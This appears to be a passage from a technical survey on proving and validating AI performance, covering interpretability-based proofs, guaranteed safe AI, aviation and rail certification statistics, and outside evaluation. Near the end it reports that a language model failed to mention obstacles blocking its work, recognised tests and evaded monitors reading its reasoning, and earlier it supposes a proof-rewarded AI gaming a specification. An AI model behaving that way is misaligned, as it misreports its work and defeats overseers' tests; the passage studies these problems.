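For tasks with an exact definition, understanding how a network works can make a proof much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. Using mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that networks learn, the researchers found that the transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to.

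A trained network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If a network followed this rule exactly, the hardest case among sequences whose largest number is 60 would be one 60 and three 59s. The 60 would still get $3.4/(3.4 + 3)$, or about 53 percent, of the attention, so the network would copy it more strongly than the 59s. The 60 would get a larger share in every other case, so this one calculation covers all 885,841 sequences whose largest number is 60.

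Real networks follow the rule only approximately, so the proofs have to allow for the deviations. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of doing this, including:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Analyse the network's three main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2 |

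The proofs give a lower limit on accuracy averaged over all possible sequences, which is more than a test on a sample can guarantee. They don't show that the model gives the right answer for any particular sequence.

Accuracy drops because the proof must assume the worst possible errors from the unexplained parts of the network. Suppose ten parts each add an error of up to 0.1. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, they will usually add up to about 0.3 or less, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up as a central obstacle to larger proofs.

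The assumption also makes compact proofs a strict test of an explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that researchers may find one mechanism behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it. In a compact proof, missing those mechanisms lowers the accuracy that can be proved.

Later work extended the approach to other small, exactly defined tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering five objects. Its more complete explanation gave tighter bounds from more compact proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof of how a ReLU layer adds numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock.

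Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate the process with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations at many layers as combinations of a few features. The errors in that description build up from layer to layer as rounding errors do, so limiting how much each layer stretches distances would reduce this buildup too.

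The method did not produce a useful bound for a complete model. In the main experiments, which used a small language model that writes children's stories, the bound was informative only within single layers. Much of the error came from features that act on the same unit. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30 to 80 percent, while the error in reconstructing the activations rose by 20 percent. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that proofs based on interpretability still work only on small models.

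A compact proof about a large model would still need a definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for giving a harmless reply.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on proof. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that this is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. The result might be a theorem of the form

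$$P_{W}(\text{harm}) \le \delta$$

where $W$ is the world model and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk.

Dickson replied in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no model of the physical world is accurate enough to turn them into strong guarantees about real events. Formal tools checked software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing for faults in the code, but didn't prove that the rover would land. To predict whether a new virus is harmful, a model might have to simulate years of activity in a human body, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Developers would also need detailed measurements of the world as starting data for the simulation, and inspectors would need a way to confirm that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

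Defenders of the framework answer that this objection concerns a much broader goal than theirs. They propose, for example, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. Suppose a synthesiser must refuse any order that contains a 50-letter sequence from a fixed list. Proving that property requires a model of the machine but not of the human body. The proof would not cover pathogens missing from the list, or 49-letter fragments that a customer could join later.

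A world model can also allow for ignorance by giving ranges instead of exact predictions, and monitors can check whether events still fit the model. These measures help, but the theorem's guarantee is still limited by the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose $\delta$ is one in a billion, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits something important. The best upper bound anyone can then claim on the probability of harm is slightly more than 1 percent, and making $\delta$ smaller hardly lowers it.

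Dickson's objection therefore succeeds against promises that an AI system will never harm anyone, but it is much weaker against narrow promises about machines and software. The remaining disagreement is whether enough narrow promises would make advanced AI safe.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The British research funder ARIA has backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

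ARIA changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so a dedicated team to develop these abilities seemed much less valuable. The programme cancelled that part and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for modelling and proof. In a revised plan from May 2026, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Nora Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

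Software is a natural place to start because the proof is about the program itself, and there is a precedent. An American military research programme used verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, in vehicles such as a crewed helicopter, and the vehicles withstood sustained hacking attempts. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions. A separate team will attack each system to test it.

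Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with particular care. The plan also treats some of Dickson's concerns as unsolved problems, including how someone who receives a proof can know that it describes the system in question, and how to reflect the views of the people affected when choosing an acceptable level of risk.

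### When AI writes the proofs

AI can now produce machine-checked proofs on a scale that was not possible when this debate began. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers produced with an unreleased model. About 45 percent of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

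Proof search suits AI because a wrong attempt does no damage. Lean checks each step with a small program called its kernel, so nobody has to trust the model that found the proof. The kernel can have bugs, and developers fixed one in 2026, but it is far smaller than the systems it helps to check. AI might similarly help verify neural networks by searching for contracts between layers or certificates for a closed loop, which are hard to find but easier to check. Verification would still be computationally hard in the worst case.

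The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. A natural requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x \quad \text{for every file } x$$

A program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies this specification without compressing anything. An AI system rewarded for finding proofs could produce that program, along with a proof that Lean would accept.

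Something similar can happen when people read a Lean proof as support for a larger claim. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). In one case, the main result is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not presented the code as covering every main result. Xena recommends several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, and noted in November that nobody had yet applied them systematically to this release.

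Mathematicians can settle such cases by comparing the Lean statement with the one in the paper. Engineers checking a runway detector have no such statement, because the requirement exists only as an informal idea of what the detector is for. AI can still help them write the requirement down. Zheng and colleagues suggest using language models to extract requirements from documents and identify missing assumptions, then checking the results independently. A language model's review might well reveal that the runway requirement omits fog. But engineers would need measurements to find out how often fog occurs at the listed airports and how the detector performs in it.

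## What can validation before deployment establish?

The usual way to measure how well a system performs is to run trials and count failures. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is then $(1-p)^n$. Testers who see a clean record can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any $p$ that would make such a record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they can't rule out is given by

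$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean trials therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3 percent.

Some of the failure rates in the illustrative hazard table of Durand and colleagues are far out of reach of this method:

| Failure | Allowed rate | Clean approaches needed |
|---|---|---|
| Runway not detected | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
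| Wrong latitude | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Wrong pitch angle | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

Aviation guidance also sets limits per flight hour. For catastrophic failures the limit is one per billion hours, and showing by testing that a network meets it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years. A single failure in $n$ hours raises the upper bound on the failure rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and if engineers retrain the network to fix the fault, the retrained network is a new one with no test record.

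Conventional avionics software can't pass such a test either. Engineers rely instead on the links from requirements to code, which a trained network lacks.

### When trials are not independent

Frames from one approach share the same runway, weather and light, so a detector that finds the runway in one will probably find it in the rest. A camera that takes 300 frames per approach produces 30,000 frames in 100 approaches. If the detector finds the runway in all of them and each approach effectively counts as one trial, the formula gives a limit of 3 percent. Counting every frame as a separate trial would give 0.01 percent.

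Choosing a network by its test results also invalidates the calculation. Suppose a team tests 20 candidate networks on 300 images each, and every candidate has a true failure rate of 1 percent. Each candidate has about a 5 percent chance of making no errors. If the candidates' errors are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one candidate makes none. The team would then report that this network's failure rate is below 1 percent, with more confidence than the test supports.

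Durand and colleagues propose that a separate team keep the final test images, so that developers never see them. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, likewise asks for test data that share no examples with the training data. EASA warns in the second issue of its AI Concept Paper (2024) that adjusting the data or the training after a poor result may make the test set unusable.

### When the world differs from the test

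Suppose a runway detector passes 30,000 approaches in clear weather without a failure. That supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 in clear weather. If 2 percent of real approaches are in fog and the detector always fails there, it will fail in at least 2 percent of all approaches, 200 times that limit. More clear-weather trials can't reveal this. Without further assumptions, the test can support a limit of 1 in 10,000 overall only if the conditions it leaves out make up less than 1 in 10,000 real approaches.

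Conditions can also change after the test, which researchers call distribution shift. The easiest change to handle is in how often known conditions occur. If the detector misses 1 runway in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog, its overall miss rate is about 3 in 10,000 when fog accounts for 2 percent of approaches. If the airline adds foggier airports and that share rises to 10 percent, the rate becomes about 11 in 10,000. Engineers can calculate this without new trials because they measured each condition separately. They can't do the same for conditions the test didn't include, such as a new kind of runway lighting or wildfire smoke.

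### Listing the conditions and filling them with data

Engineers can first list the full set of operating conditions, known as the operational design domain, and compare their data with it. One method in EASA's guidance divides the range of each operating parameter into intervals and counts the examples in every combination. This works for a few parameters. With ten parameters and five intervals each, there are about 9.8 million combinations, and 30 examples of each would require about 293 million images. Engineers also can't use the count to find a parameter that nobody listed.

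Images have many features that no list of parameters captures, and EASA gives the example of backgrounds, which engineers can't enumerate. It also mentions a program called a distribution discriminator, which estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the intended domain. Testers check that it gives a high probability for data from inside the domain and a low one for data from outside, but they have to think of the outside examples themselves. EASA concludes from a European research project that judging whether data are complete takes extensive expert work in most cases.

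Even data with good coverage can give misleading validation results if they come from different equipment than the system uses in operation. EASA lists the use of different cameras in design and operation as one source of error.

### Simulating rare failures

Simulation can produce conditions that are rare or dangerous in real flight. Suppose fog occurs on 1 approach in 1,000 and the detector misses the runway on a tenth of those, so it fails on 1 approach in 10,000. If testers simulate the usual mix of weather, they will see about one failure in 10,000 runs. If they simulate only fog, 1,000 runs will produce about 100 failures. They can multiply the measured 10 percent failure rate by the frequency of fog to get the overall failure rate.

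This is a simple form of importance sampling. Durand and colleagues base their framework on a statistical verifier that uses this technique. The verifier searches the space of simulated conditions, fits a simpler model to the results and uses that model to estimate the failure probability.

The estimate depends on how realistic the simulator is. If its fog is thinner than real fog, the detector might miss 1 percent of the simulated runways but 10 percent of real ones. More runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Durand and colleagues therefore want applicants to validate any simulator with flight tests, which brings back some of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid.

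### Limits on the error rate

EASA asks applicants for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. One classical bound, which holds with probability $1 - \delta$, is

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a pattern this family of networks can fit. For $d = 100{,}000$, a million examples and 95 percent confidence, the limit on the gap is about 55 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks.

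A separate test set does much better. By a standard inequality for averages, about 18,000 independent test images are enough to estimate the true error rate to within 1 percentage point, again with 95 percent confidence, however complicated the network is. Neither calculation depends on the training algorithm, because the first covers every network in the family and the second uses only the finished network's answers.

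The tests can also take the network's structure into account. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that code coverage means little for a neural network, because one test case can reach 100 percent. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) analyse the network's layers to divide the possible images into classes. They use these classes in statistical tests that estimate the chance of a dangerous error, with an upper confidence limit.

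### Combining several detectors

Peleska and colleagues study obstacle detection for unstaffed freight trains and calculate that cameras alone could keep the hazard rate below one per ten million hours. Confirming that rate by testing the complete system would take 30 million hours without a hazard, or about 3,400 years.

Redundancy makes the smaller figure possible. The design has three subsystems, each with two channels, and the train switches to a safe state unless all three agree, so the system misses an obstacle only if all three miss it. If each subsystem misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and their errors are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion. Each subsystem needs about 3,000 trials without a miss to support the 1-in-1,000 figure.

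Multiplying the subsystems' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if their misses are independent, and fog can make them fail together. Suppose each of three subsystems misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 in clear weather and half of all obstacles in fog, and there is fog 1 percent of the time. Each subsystem then misses about 0.6 percent of obstacles on average, and multiplying the three averages gives about 2 in 10 million. But in fog all three miss the same obstacle one time in eight, so the true rate is at least 1 in 800, nearly 6,000 times higher. Engineers can reduce shared weaknesses by adding radar or infrared sensors, as Peleska and colleagues suggest, but proving independence by testing the combined system would again take millions of hours.

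The result also applies only to trains at up to 120 kilometres per hour, because nobody had published reliable failure figures for camera-based detectors at higher speeds. Peleska and colleagues consider it impossible today to convincingly certify driverless high-speed passenger trains in open railway environments.

### Monitoring and safety cases

Some changes can't be tested in advance, so operators have to look for them in service. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. A record of weather and camera settings could show that conditions have moved outside the tested range. But if a detector misses a runway and no other system or person detects the error, the log contains only an image with no runway reported. Monitoring also produces evidence after people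 have been exposed to the risk.

A safety case brings the different kinds of evidence together in one written argument. For the runway detector, the main claim might be that it misses fewer than 1 runway in 10,000. Supporting claims would be that the list of conditions is complete, that the test images match those conditions, that the error estimate is valid, and that the aircraft runs the same network that the testers used. Writing this down helps reviewers find missing steps, but it can't strengthen the weakest claim, which here is probably that the list of conditions is complete.

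Peleska and colleagues use ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, to consider how to argue that the train's detector is safe. Existing European rail standards would still cover the conventional parts. This division limits the difficult part of the safety argument to the detector, though the conventional parts can only act on obstacles that the detector reports.

The first American case avoided most of these difficulties because the function chosen for the network could do little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who make the decision themselves. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on a way to show that the network complies with existing rules.

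### What regulators and standards ask in late 2026

Most of the rules for aviation are still in development. International standards bodies have published some guidance for cars and for neural networks in general. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, including how to argue that the AI is safe. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

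| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Aviation AI that assists or works with people | Guidance, published March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Released for comment, June 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules on AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Comments closed; not in force |
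| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aeronautical systems | Draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety in road vehicles | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for neural-network robustness | Published 2023 |

EASA published its proposed rules in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September the agency had not responded to the comments, and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA announced that it would also take comments on the new Concept Paper until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

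EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE are developing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) confirms that it was still unpublished on 2 October, and EUROCAE does not expect to publish the supporting information and use cases until June 2027.

Aviation software has a level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to D, for those whose failure would be minor. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first version of the forthcoming standard covers only levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. EASA also plans to exclude A and B at first. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on how developers build a network and not enough on the deployed network. The agency wants evidence about the deployed network's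 precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes.

Formal methods have a supporting role in EASA's guidance. EASA calls them promising for checking robustness but says that current methods appear limited to local evaluations, such as checking inputs close to one example. They can also find adversarial examples for testers or help confirm that the deployed version kept the trained network's properties. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study with Collins, applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. It found that they could support several certification objectives but needed to scale better. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) similarly concludes that formal methods can give strong guarantees for selected properties, but that nobody has used them to show that a network follows a required policy over its whole input space.

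EASA's 2024 guidance doesn't favour backpropagation or any other way of computing weight updates. Applicants must document the learning algorithm, the loss and the starting weights. They must also show that training is reproducible and analyse how small changes to the data or starting weights affect the result. A team using Forward-Forward would have to produce the same evidence as any other team, with less industrial experience to draw on.

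Under its guidance, EASA won't accept systems that keep learning in operation, and for now it limits learning from unlabelled data to level D or its equivalents. This limit wouldn't affect Forward-Forward with labelled images, which is supervised learning. Hebbian networks could be harder to classify, because their hidden layers learn without labels even if the output layer uses them.

Durand and colleagues argue that the finished model and a protected test set are enough to check performance, so the certifier need not consider how the model was trained. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points to a practical advantage of statistical certification over proofs with SMT solvers, which need full access to a model's architecture and weights. An outside regulator may not have that access.

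### Language models that recognise a test

Nobody can list all the conditions in which people will use a language model, since they can type anything. A language model may also recognize that it is being tested, which a runway detector can't do.

OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to the system card, OpenAI's account of the models' safety tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Passages from the card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) also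 report that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, the usual statistics fail. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 percent of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests, and never on those it does. If it recognises 90 percent of 3,000 tests, they will reveal about three failures, a rate of 0.1 percent. The rate in real use will be ten times as high. If the model recognises every test, there will be no failures, and the formula will give an upper limit of 0.1 percent, which is also ten times too low. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct either figure.

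If testers knew which 300 tests the model had taken for real tasks, they would find the three failures among them and get the right failure rate. But they have to infer which tests those were from what the model writes or from its internal activity. If the model suspected a test without mentioning it, that test would end up in the wrong group. This sorting becomes less reliable as the model gets better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

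More realistic tests would help, as would records of real use if developers can check them for misbehaviour. Neither is easy before release, when the model has had few real users.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

Developers choose which tests to run and which results to report, so some now give outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it has given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

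In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information. It can also ask them to delay publication, so some findings could reach the public after people have started using a model.

Assessors with this access may be able to find out whether a developer dropped an unfavourable test or changed the model after seeing the results. That would address the problem of the 20 candidate networks, in which the reported record makes the system look better than it is. It wouldn't solve the sampling problem, because 3,000 tests give the same limit whether an assessor or a developer runs them, and a model may recognise the tests in either case.

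### Goodness as a monitor

Layer-local training doesn't improve any of these limits. If two networks pass the same 30,000 independent trials, testers can claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for each, whether it was trained by backpropagation or one layer at a time. But local training might give engineers more internal signals to monitor.

In a Forward-Forward network, an image may be unlike the training data if no label gives it high goodness. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm when the highest total goodness over all the labels falls below a limit. In the German Aerospace Center's networks, the class scores at each layer would provide this measure in one run.

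The training objective doesn't lower the goodness of unfamiliar images, though, because Hinton's negative examples are familiar images with wrong labels. The clothing that Tosato and colleagues left out of training did activate the network's units more weakly than familiar clothing. A monitor might detect this difference, but a lower average is useful only if the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images seldom overlap.

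Goodness also depends on contrast. Halving the input to a ReLU layer without biases reduces its goodness to a quarter. A dim picture of a familiar runway could therefore set off the alarm, while a bright picture of something new could pass. Hinton divides each layer's output by its length before passing it on, which would remove this effect from later layers, but a monitor that used only those layers might miss the loss of contrast caused by fog.

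False alarms are a problem for any monitor that looks for rare events. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 99 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of familiar images. In a million images, it would raise about 99 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. If each alarm made the aircraft abandon its approach, the monitor would be unusable.

Networks trained by backpropagation can have monitors too. Engineers can track the highest class probability or check whether hidden activations stay within the ranges recorded in training. A useful experiment would test every monitor on the same images, at the same false-alarm rate, and count how many unfamiliar images each one flags. If goodness flagged more, that would be an advantage of Forward-Forward. Training the same network by backpropagation on the goodness objective would show whether local training contributed to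 that advantage.

A monitor also needs validation, and the same formula applies. To claim that it misses fewer than 1 percent of unfamiliar images, testers need about 300 correct alarms in a row on a representative sample of such images. They can collect pictures of fog, snow and smoke, but they can't sample conditions that nobody has thought of.
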